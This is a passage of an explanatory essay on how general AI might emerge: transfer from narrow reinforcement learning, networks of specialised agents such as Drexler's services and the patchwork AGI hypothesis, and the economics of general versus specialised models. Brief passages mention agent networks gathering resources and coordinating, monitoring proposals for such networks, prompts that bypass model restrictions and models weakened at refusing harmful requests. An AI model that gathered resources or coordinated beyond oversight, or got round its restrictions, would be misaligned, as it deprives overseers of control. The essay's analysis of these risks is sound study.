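At the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It received a reward for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but no examples of how to reason. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rest of the group:

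advantage = (*r* − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the correct answers have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the correct answers more likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches without being taught to. These habits are widely useful, but they did not make the model good at everything. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and it followed detailed instructions correctly in only 46.6% of cases on a standard test. The finished model, R1, reached 83.3% on the same test after DeepSeek added conversational and other general training.

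In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, their gains in mathematics had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions from a larger model.

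Both training methods greatly improved the model's mathematics score on AIME 2024, from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement and to 52.0% with imitation. On programming problems, reinforcement raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. The score for following instructions barely changed with reinforcement, from 69.2% to 70.0%, but fell to 42.3% with imitation. The training method therefore mattered more for transfer than the subject did.

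The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. On this measure, reinforcement learning scored +79.6 for other kinds of reasoning. But nearly nine tenths of the average gain on those tests comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% on the same test for the same model before reinforcement learning. The 10.7% starting score probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the test, so most of the apparent gain may not be new ability.

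Cheng and colleagues also gave a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same mathematical training. They ran the following tests on each model before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test (score in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
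| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse, calling other software | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The same data made Qwen better at science and planning and worse at using tools, while it had the opposite effects on Gemma. A developer could not have predicted this from the mathematics scores alone. Both models also became somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests, though nothing in the training was about safety.

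### Why the effects differ

Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model already has a stock of methods for solving problems, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it uses each one. Under their simplifying assumptions, training ends up restricting the model to the methods it favoured, while keeping their relative frequencies as they were. On a new problem, the chance of choosing a method that works is then

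(old chance of a favoured method that works)/(old chance of any favoured method).

Suppose a model uses method A on 20% of problems, B on 30% and C on 50%, and mathematical training favours A and B so strongly that the model stops using C. On a planning problem that only A can solve, the chance of choosing the right method doubles from 20% to 40%. On a problem that needs C, it falls from 50% to zero. Whether the training helps depends on which method the new task needs and how often the model used each method before.

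Their measurements partly support this. Across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different methods Qwen used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But in 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method the original model had not used in 16 attempts. These methods might be new, or just too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

Repeated attempts also suggest that the original Qwen already had much of the ability. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, it solved 90% of them at least once. The trained model solved 83%, although it was twice as likely to be right on a single attempt. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some of these successes will have been lucky guesses. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the original model could rarely solve, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

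Training on visual tasks can also improve performance on some tasks and harm it on others. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one of six kinds of visual task at a time and tested them on all six. The improvements added up to 33.1 points after training on cognition tasks and 17.1 after training on geometry, which also made the model worse at some other tasks. *Gym-V* suggests that training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another. Transfer was even rarer among games that take many turns.

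### How much of the ability was already there

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that these gains depend on the starting model. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, with almost no programming among them, raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. This gain may not show transfer from mathematics to code, because a copy trained on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a second model rating its answers, scored 82.3%. That copy also scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics.

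If training on chat improves a model's mathematics about as much as training on mathematics problems does, the model cannot be learning much mathematics from the problems themselves. More likely, either kind of training helps it use what it had already learned. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain in mathematics and code was in place after only 1,000 prompts, which supports this explanation. However, the chat-trained copy was far better at conversation than any version trained with a checker for correct answers.

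*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares the directions in which training on different subjects changes a model. Training on tables of data pushed the model in a direction that also helped with science, simulation and logic. Training on mathematics and programming pushed it in directions that opposed each other and those of almost every other subject. The paper suggests this happened because developers had already trained the starting models so heavily on both that more practice only sharpened existing skills. This could be consistent with the previous result if the first stage of reinforcement learning helps almost everywhere and later stages become more specialised, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

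Training on games can improve other abilities in a model that is already general. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games drawn with text characters. The model then correctly answered 63.5% of 3,100 reasoning problems that were not part of the training, compared with 56.0% for the original model, 62.3% for a copy trained on mathematics and 59.0% for one trained on code. On harder tests of contest mathematics and software repair, the changes were inconclusive. AlphaGo had far more practice at Go but gained no other abilities, presumably because it had no other knowledge for the practice to improve.

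All of these language-model experiments began with a model already trained on broad data. DeepSeek's base model, for example, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this exposure allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The experiments therefore show that narrow training can make a general model better at other things, but not that it can make a narrow model general, which the by-product route requires if an applied project starts from nothing.

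### Transfer from programming to other work

Programming is the most commercially important case, and training on some programming tasks seems to transfer well to similar ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved significantly on five independent sets of tasks, including three that were released after the researchers had collected their training data. It also improved when running inside software it had not used in training. However, all five sets were programming tasks.

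Other results suggest that a little variety in training matters even within programming. According to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), agents that practise only fixing reported bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or building libraries. Outside programming, *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026) found that agents built for programming did not generalise to complex business workflows, although their fluency with software helped.

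Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes this as a sign that models get good only at what they practise. In reinforcement learning, developers often build a separate practice environment for each weakness they find, and building one can take an engineer a week. Reed also thinks most text is the wrong kind of data. It describes how people negotiate or run a company but contains few records of them doing it, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself.

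This distinction is useful, but Reed's conclusion is too strong. Reed had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning would produce more than piecemeal gains, but the *GlyphBench* and chat results are at least modest evidence that it can. Reed also admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

### What separates general systems from narrow ones

The next table compares the main systems by their score, their data and what a user can ask of them.

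| System | What raises its score | What it learned from | What a user can ask for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Winning | Games of Go | A move | Superhuman but narrow |
| AlphaFold | Correct protein shapes | Proteins | A protein's shape | Extremely useful but narrow |
| Google's translator | Matching human translations | Sentence pairs on many subjects | A translation | Well informed but narrow |
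| The review model | Predicting the next byte | Product reviews | More text like a review | Good at sentiment, weak elsewhere |
| GPT-2 | Predicting the next token | 8 million varied documents | Any continuation of a text | Weak but fairly broad |
| R1-Zero | Correct answers in the right format | Mathematics, code and logic, after 14.8 trillion varied tokens | Any continuation of a text | Strong at reasoning, weaker at conversation |

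The systems with wide ability had varied data, a score that improved as they understood the data better, and an output flexible enough to express what they had learned. They were also large enough to learn methods that help only occasionally. Developers can meet these conditions without wanting a general system. But a system can miss one condition while meeting the others, and the translator lacks only a flexible enough output.

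The trading firm easily has the varied data. Its score, profit, is less suited to producing wider ability because share prices move for many reasons, so reading one patent correctly may add very little profit that training can detect. Its output is the least suited if the program can only buy and sell.

The firm could avoid both problems by first training a model to predict the text of all its documents and only then teaching it to trade. Court filings often include real contracts, which Reed would count as records of the work and not descriptions of it, so the model might well learn to draft them. But it would have learned this from predicting text, before it made its first trade. A firm in 2026 could also avoid the expense of this first stage by downloading an open language model that somebody else had already made general, so its trading program would be general from the start.

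## General ability from many narrow systems working together

In the assembly route, a network of programs can be general even if each program is narrow. A firm that downloads a general model does not need this route. The idea is older than today's models, and its early supporters doubted that one project could produce general AI at all.

### Intelligence as a collection of modules

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2014, in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had described a single project whose machine improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, perhaps within days or months. Hanson thought this rested on a mistaken idea of intelligence. In his view, intelligence is just average ability across many mental tasks, and people have it because evolution filled the brain with well-honed modules. Most tasks use many of these modules at once.

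Software combines modules, and engineers improve them a few at a time. Hanson thought that a system able to do a wide range of tasks well would probably need thousands of good modules, far more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could invent. He thought that people who expected one project to invent superintelligence were making the same mistake as someone in the year 1000 who heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, and pictured a blacksmith forging an industry alone.

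According to a summary of Hanson's views by AI Impacts, a research group, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his views. Language models are a strong candidate, since GPT-2 picked up several skills from a single training objective without anyone building a module for each. A trained network may well contain thousands of specialised parts, but one project can produce them all in one training run.

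Hanson could reply that millions of people wrote the text, so no project invented the knowledge by itself. That is true, but one project could still collect it. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a small team could outpace the whole world than against the claim that a single team could build a general system.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler treated translation as one example of a much larger scheme called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that software performs for a client, such as recognising images or designing a machine part. Complex services can use simpler ones, and some services only choose and coordinate others.

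The collection of narrow systems becomes general by including a service that develops new services. Drexler argues that AI could provide this service. If AI can gradually automate every human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research too.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and nobody sells software for this. The development service would ask what the hospital needs, suggest designs, build and test a model, monitor it in use, and improve it from feedback. The finished program would be narrow. But if the service could do this for any request, the collection of programs could acquire any ability, which Drexler treats as equivalent to general intelligence.

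Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service can yet do. To find the right tile, the system could describe each task and each service by a list of numbers and compare them:

similarity = (*t* · *s*)/(|*t*| |*s*|)

Here *t* is the list for the task and *s* is the list for the service. Suppose the three numbers stand for law, chemistry and images, and a request to check a battery patent is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A contract service at (1, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, a chemistry service at (0, 1, 0) has 0.8, and a patent service at (0.7, 0.7, 0) has 0.99. The system therefore chooses the patent service. If no existing service is close to the request, the system sends it to the development service, which takes longer and needs a fuller description of the task. Real systems use tens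 to thousands of numbers, and online shops already match searches to products this way.

Drexler expected the services to remain specialised because specialisation helps with both learning and working. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, so there is little to gain from merging them. In 2019, Drexler wrote that it was hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across all of human knowledge. General language models have since made it much easier to imagine, and Matthew Barnett later criticised Drexler's forecast on similar grounds.

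One of Drexler's own examples, a translation network with thousands of small "experts", also fits a single general model. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to several experts. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of wording and meaning without anyone assigning these roles. This division of labour arose inside one network that one team trained as a unit, so we cannot infer from the advantages of specialisation whether general AI will be one system or many.

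Drexler's scheme might also depend on dedicated research for one crucial service, the one that can develop any other service. Applied companies could supply almost all of the services, but this one amounts to automated AI research, and AI laboratories are more likely to build it than a firm that wants better translations.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the idea to AI agents. The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that can together do what people do although each falls short of AGI. They start from the uneven abilities of current models, which can reason at the level of a PhD student on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one.

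A patchwork can form only if its agents have complementary skills. Agents' skills differ because of their training, the tools they can use, and their scaffolding, which is the software around a model that sets the steps it follows. Scaffolding for legal work, for example, makes an agent better at law but may make it worse at everything else, so even agents with similar models become specialists.

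The agents can then delegate each task to whichever has the most skill or the right tools, and divide up any task that no single agent can do. A coordinating agent could manage this, but the agents might also find one another directly or buy each other's services.

Agents need a common way to communicate to delegate tasks to each other. Tomašev and colleagues point to two shared standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside data and tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

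Companies would join such a network to save money. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. But connecting agents also costs money. If a general model charges $1 for a job and a specialist charges 30 cents, using the specialist saves money only if the handover costs less than 70 cents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect the network to stay sparse while connection costs are high, and to grow very quickly if common standards bring them close to zero.

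Their example is a financial report that may be too much for any single agent:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B for market news and company filings, which B finds by searching.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, takes figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

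The group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone, but the members differ mainly in their tools. If agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might not need the others, and agents that can both search and run code are now common. The example also covers only one kind of work, while a patchwork AGI would need to do virtually all kinds, including many that nobody had arranged in advance.

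Tomašev and colleagues also compare groups of agents to companies, research institutes and financial markets, which can do things that no individual can. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) advises against basing arguments on such comparisons. Groups of people can be stupid as well as intelligent, and commercial pressure may soon make networks of agents quite unlike human societies. The comparison makes the hypothesis plausible, but testing it requires evidence from AI agents themselves.

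### How anyone would recognise it

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, because there would be no single system to test. The main sign that Tomašev and colleagues propose is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They suggest that monitors track:

- the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete;
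- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability;
- whether some agents settle into stable, closely connected groups, which they call "intelligence cores";
- sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially if the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more.

The main sign would miss one kind of general network. Let *A*₁ be the set of tasks that the first agent can do alone, *A*₂ the set for the second, and so on. If the network only sends each task to the right agent, it can do at most

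*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ,

the tasks that at least one agent can do. With enough specialists, this could cover all human work, and Drexler would count the network as general. But it would never solve a task that was beyond all of its members, so it would not show the sign.

A group of agents could also seem able to do something one agent can't only because the group has more total working time. Ten copies of a model can finish in a day what one copy would need ten days to do, so whether one copy "can" do the task depends on how long it is allowed. A useful test would have to give the single agent the same total budget as the group. Even then, somebody would need to see the whole network, which is difficult when agents belong to different companies and can copy themselves or create others.

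### Whether the parts are really narrow

The original assembly route starts with narrow parts, but today's agents are generally not narrow. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the agents may be copies of one model, and see this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other.

When all the agents in a team share a model, the team may be unnecessary. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a single agent that carried out the whole workflow in one long conversation did about as well as a team of same-model agents, and cost less. It cost less partly because a single agent can reuse its stored processing of the earlier conversation, which separate agents would have to repeat. Different models cannot share this stored processing, so the result does not apply to teams that combine them.

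A model's specialist label can also be misleading. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with two versions that other developers had fine-tuned for physics and chemistry. The ordinary version did better in all the sciences tested, with an especially clear lead in physics and chemistry. Only a specialist answered some questions correctly, but these questions were spread fairly evenly across subjects rather than concentrated in the specialists' own fields.

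In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) argues that general language models are a necessary part of AGI but lack a control layer that selects relevant knowledge, checks the reasoning, keeps track of earlier commitments, and determines when several agents have reached a sound conclusion. In one demonstration, every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after seeing two examples in which a minus sign meant "plus". This supports Chang's point that a model's behaviour depends heavily on context. But Chang's tests of the control layer concern causal judgement and the tendency to give in to users, so they are not evidence that coordination produces general ability.

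Where the general ability of a network of AI systems comes from depends largely on what its parts are. If a thousand applied companies connect agents that all run on general models, the network may be able to do more than any one agent, but most of its breadth came from the organisations that trained the models. Connecting the agents would then be a way to extend general-purpose AI towards AGI, but it would not explain how narrow software became general.

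### Mixed teams against single models

The ideal experiment would give a team of narrow systems and one strong general model the same budget and compare them on a wide range of work. Several experiments from 2026 partly match this design.

Marjanović and colleagues built teams from 23 models, including four science specialists, and tested them on three sets of difficult science questions. To get one answer from a team, they sent the question to one chosen model, took a vote, or had another model judge the answers. Larger teams would have done much better if the best model for each question had always been chosen. In practice, adding models nearly always made the results worse, and most teams did worse than their own best member. Teams from a single family of models did best, though usually this only meant that their results dropped the least.

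Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose three models vote on questions with two possible answers, their errors are independent, and they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right with probability

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792.

The vote is right about 79% of the time, so asking the best model alone would have been better. Marjanović and colleagues did not match the amount of computing used, but the voting teams generated far more answers than the single models, so a lack of computing does not explain their failure. The teams only chose between complete answers, so these experiments did not test dividing work, which is what the patchwork hypothesis is mostly about.

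*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) did divide it. One model planned each task and another carried out the plan, and the comparison was with teams in which the same model did both. These were the best results for mixed teams:

| Test | Planner and executor | Score | Cost per task | Same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, using software tools | GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.042 | GLM-5.1: 72.4% at about twice the cost |
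| MedAgentBench, medical tasks | GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | $0.011 | Claude Opus 4.6: same score at about 6 times the cost |
| FinanceBench, financial questions | Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0% | $0.009 | Claude Opus 4.6: lower score at 23 times the cost |
| IMO-AnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | $0.108 | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.2% at $1.283 |
| SWEBench, software repair | GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2% | $0.021 | Best same-model team: about 68% at a higher cost |

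The large savings support the claim that cost will push companies towards mixed teams. However, they depend on running 1,000 tasks at once on rented graphics chips, and picking the best of many mixed teams after the test probably overstates them a little. More importantly, the executors are cheaper general models rather than narrow systems, and they are specialised only in the role they were given.

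*Dr. MAS* (2026) found a similar saving on search tasks. A team that used a larger model to check the work and smaller ones to search and answer did almost as well as a team of larger models and cost 41.8% less.

*AgentRoom* (2026) compares a team with a single stronger model at a similar budget, but only on one programming task. Two agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.662 on average, against 0.544 for one agent running the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cost about two-thirds as much. Both agents in the team ran the same model, so this is evidence for teamwork but not for specialisation. Results for pairs of different models were mixed. The judge scored Sonnet with OpenAI's Codex higher than two Sonnets, but the mixed pair's programs passed about half as many tests. There were only four runs with the mixed pair, and the judge scored three of them.

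So dividing work can make general models cheaper and sometimes better. None of these experiments shows a collection of narrow systems becoming general, because nearly all the parts could already attempt almost any written task.

### The Navier–Stokes team

The most impressive result from a large team of agents came from a dedicated research programme. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, because a smooth outside force can drive a fluid that starts at rest to speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

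According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents all ran on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The company divided them into groups, whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others tried to prove that they do not.

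A smaller group of nearly 100 agents made the first breakthrough. They worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a way for the equations to break down without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that received this kind of help found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

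The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on talking to each other. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

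People who believe that AGI could be a collective can cite this case, in which a group of agents solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years. But the group differed from a spontaneous patchwork in almost every other way. The agents were copies of one general model, and a single company owned them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The case is therefore an example of deliberate assembly inside a laboratory that already aims at AGI.

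It is also impossible to tell how much the teamwork contributed. OpenAI does not report what one agent could have done with the same 130 billion tokens. During the effort, it switched the agents to a further trained version of the model, and within the same few days the number of agents grew and their coordination improved.

### A mathematical model of sudden coordination

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026), a theoretical paper from the same month, separates these causes by showing that a population of agents can change abruptly when only their coordination improves.

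The agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer, like drivers at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents without roles end up choosing at random and average 2.5 points, but agents with a signal for which of them should go average 4.

In the model, that something is reputation. Every agent has a record of its past choices, and its partner gets an imperfect view of it. The agent with the stronger record of going goes again, the other defers, and both choices are added to their records. Small differences can therefore grow into lasting roles, unless the records fade first. Which of these happens depends on

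gain = persistence × ability × channel × conventions.

Persistence measures how strongly choices stay on the record, and ability measures how well an agent works out its role from what it sees. The channel term covers how clearly agents see each other's records and how the platform pairs agents. Conventions are the shared rules that give the records meaning. Roles emerge and sustain themselves once the gain is above 1.

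Suppose the gain is 0.6 when agents meet at random. If the platform instead uses agents' records to pair those that usually go with those that usually defer, the gain can double to 1.2, and the population divides into roles. No agent has become more capable, so testing agents individually would presumably give the same results as before. But pairing can at most double the gain, so if the gain is below 0.5 with random pairing, no pairing rule will be enough by itself to divide the population into roles.

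Someone watching the whole population would get a warning as the gain approaches the threshold, because the variation in the agents' records grows in proportion to 1/(1 − gain). It is twice its base level at a gain of 0.5 and ten times its base level at 0.9.

Puelma Touzel proposes this as a mechanism for the patchwork hypothesis, but the result comes from equations and simulations of very simple agents, not from experiments with language models. At the threshold, the agents divide into those that go and those that defer, which is a long way from general intelligence. A direct test would improve only how a population of narrow agents communicates, or how a platform pairs them, and see whether the group could then do new kinds of work.

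## Whether specialised or general software is cheaper and more useful

A company with a practical problem will usually buy or build whatever solves it best for the money. If that is nearly always a specialised program, applied projects have little reason to work on general AI, even if it is technically possible. If general software is better value, even a firm with a single problem has a reason to use it and perhaps to build it.

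### Szabo's argument from the division of labour

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of "smart contracts", argued in a 2011 blog post that specialised machines would easily outcompete a general intelligence in the market. The modern economy is productive because people and firms specialise, and he saw the same pattern in computing. Engineers had automated human thought one piece at a time, beginning with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. There had been a period of very fast growth in each of these areas, but never in intelligence as a whole.

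Specialised software is still cheaper and more useful than general software for arithmetic. A spreadsheet calculates a payroll faster than a large language model, costs almost nothing and does not make mistakes in addition. General models often run a short program to calculate an exact sum.

Szabo also thought that learning programs needed an accurate simulation of their subject, and that good simulations existed for little beyond electronics and simple mechanics. He thought machines could not learn by reading instead, because almost everything people had written was close to meaningless to a computer. Language models have largely removed the obstacle to learning from text. The need for simulations remains in a weaker form, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers.

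A reader replied under the post that the market rewards breadth too. Google was trying to answer any question a user might ask, and people would want that service even if they had many specialised programs. The comparison with the economy also fits software less well, since people specialise partly because learning a trade takes years. A lawyer who retrains as a chemist has to spend those years again, whereas a program can hold both subjects and costs almost nothing to copy.

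### The case from security and engineering

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, defend specialisation mainly on other grounds. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks. They point out that some familiar objections to specialisation apply only to humans. For example, repetitive work bores and injures people on assembly lines, but this is no reason to give a program more varied work.

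A statistical result called Stein's paradox is harder to answer. Suppose someone measures *k* unrelated quantities once each and gets *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious method is to accept each measurement as it stands. But if there are at least three quantities, the following method has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are:

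estimate of quantity *i* = (1 − (*k* − 2)/(*y*₁² + … + *y*ₖ²)) × *y*ᵢ

If the measurements are 2, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 9, so each estimate shrinks by a ninth, to about 1.8, 0.9 and 1.8. Learning from all the data together therefore beats learning from each part separately, even if the parts are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse, and a customer who needs only that quantity may gain nothing.

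Their own argument for specialised software is largely about security. Developers train general models on huge, mixed collections of web pages, in which private or malicious material is hard to find and remove. A model with more parameters is easier for an attacker to bias unnoticed. Allowing longer inputs makes a model easier to adapt to new jobs, but also gives users more ways to write prompts that bypass its restrictions. Narrow components are easier to contain, because engineers can give each one only the access it needs. They are also easier to study. For example, cryptographers have spent decades examining SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nearly all modern software now relies on it.

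El-Mhamdi and colleagues add two classic arguments from economics. Adam Smith described a pin factory that produced far more by dividing the work into 18 operations. David Ricardo showed that a less productive country can still usefully trade with a more productive one if it concentrates on what it does least badly.

Ricardo's argument about trade does not carry over well to software. Suppose that in an hour on one chip, a general model can summarise 100 contracts or translate 50, and a specialised program can summarise 20 or translate 40. The general model is better at both, but it gives up two summaries for each translation, while the specialised program gives up only half a summary. If the programs were countries, the specialised one should translate. But a country cannot replace its workers with another country's more productive ones, whereas a company with two chips can run the general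 model on both. It then gets 100 summaries and 50 translations an hour instead of 100 and 40. Specialised software is therefore worth using only if it is better at something or uses less hardware.

The paper's definition of generality also allows a compromise. It counts only the services that outside users can request, so a product that only translates would count as specialised even if it ran on a general model. The product would keep some of the security benefits of specialised software, such as limited access, but not those of a smaller model with cleaner data. Such products may be common, because engineers cannot easily write a narrow program for a task they cannot define, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that translation, drafting emails and recommending content are extremely hard to specify precisely.

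### Spreading the cost of one model

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, responded to Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services with an economic argument for general systems. He thought Drexler had overlooked foundation models. Training a new system from scratch for every job is wasteful, he argued, if developers can train one large model and adapt it cheaply to each job.

Let *F* be the cost of the general model, *c* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *s* the cost of building a separate system for one task. For *n* tasks, the general approach costs *F* + *cn* and separate systems cost *sn*. The two are equal when

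*n* = *F*/(*s* − *c*).

In Barnett's hypothetical example, the general model costs $999 billion, each adaptation costs $1 billion, and each separate system costs $1 trillion, so the break-even point is a single task. The last column of the table shows what happens if a separate system costs only $2 billion.

| Number of tasks | General model, adapted to each | Separate systems at $1 trillion each | Separate systems at $2 billion each |
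|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $2 billion |
| 10 | $1,009 billion | $10,000 billion | $20 billion |
| 999 | $1,998 billion | $999,000 billion | $1,998 billion |

If the separate systems are cheap, the general model pays for itself only once it automates 999 tasks. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on one hard task costing about as much to automate as all the tasks together. That is plausible for a task that needs broad knowledge, such as running a company, but not for reading number plates.

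The answer also depends on how much of what the general model has learned is useful for the new task. If almost none of it is, *c* can be as high as *s*, and then the general model never breaks even, however many tasks there are.

An applied company usually faces an easier choice than the one in the formula, because somebody else has already paid *F*. The company pays only a share of it through the developer's prices, or nothing if it downloads an open model. It can then compare *s* with *c* plus whatever the developer charges. In the $2 billion case, a developer with 999 customers could recover its costs by charging each of them $1 billion. A general model can therefore be the cheapest starting point even for a company that would never build one for its own use.

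Barnett expected this to concentrate AI development in the few firms that could afford the best foundation models. Barnett thought a developer whose model was two orders of magnitude behind the leader's would have effectively no market share. Progress could also look sudden, because companies would go from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything once the expensive model existed. Drexler's scheme suggested that automation would instead spread gradually, task by task.

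### Running costs

The break-even formula covers only the cost of building the software. A large general model also costs more each time somebody uses it, so Barnett still expected specialised AI to be common, with companies adapting a general model to a job and then compressing it as far as the job allowed. Translation might need only a small model, while a chief executive's job might need the broadest model available.

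A small copy of a large model is worth making if people use it often enough. If the copy costs an extra *k* to make, and each use costs *g* with the large model and *r* with the copy, it pays for itself after *k*/(*g* − *r*) uses. For example, a copy that costs $50,000 and cuts the price of a use from 1 cent to 0.1 cents breaks even after about 5.6 million uses. A bank's customer service might reach that number in a few months, but a program that helps with one firm's annual report never will.

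The next table combines building and running costs, again with invented numbers. The general model costs $1,000 million to train, $1 million to adapt to each task, and $30 million per task to run over its lifetime. A separate small system costs $50 million to build and $3 million to run. Making a small copy of the general model costs $2 million on top of the adaptation, and running the copy costs $3 million.

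| Approach | Total for 10 tasks | Total for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General model for everything | $1,310 million | $4,100 million |
| Separate small systems from scratch | $530 million | $5,300 million |
| Small copies of the general model | $1,060 million | $1,600 million |

Separate systems are cheapest when there are few tasks, but small copies of a general model are by far the cheapest when there are many. In that case, Szabo would be right that the software people use every day would be specialised, and Barnett would be right about where it came from.

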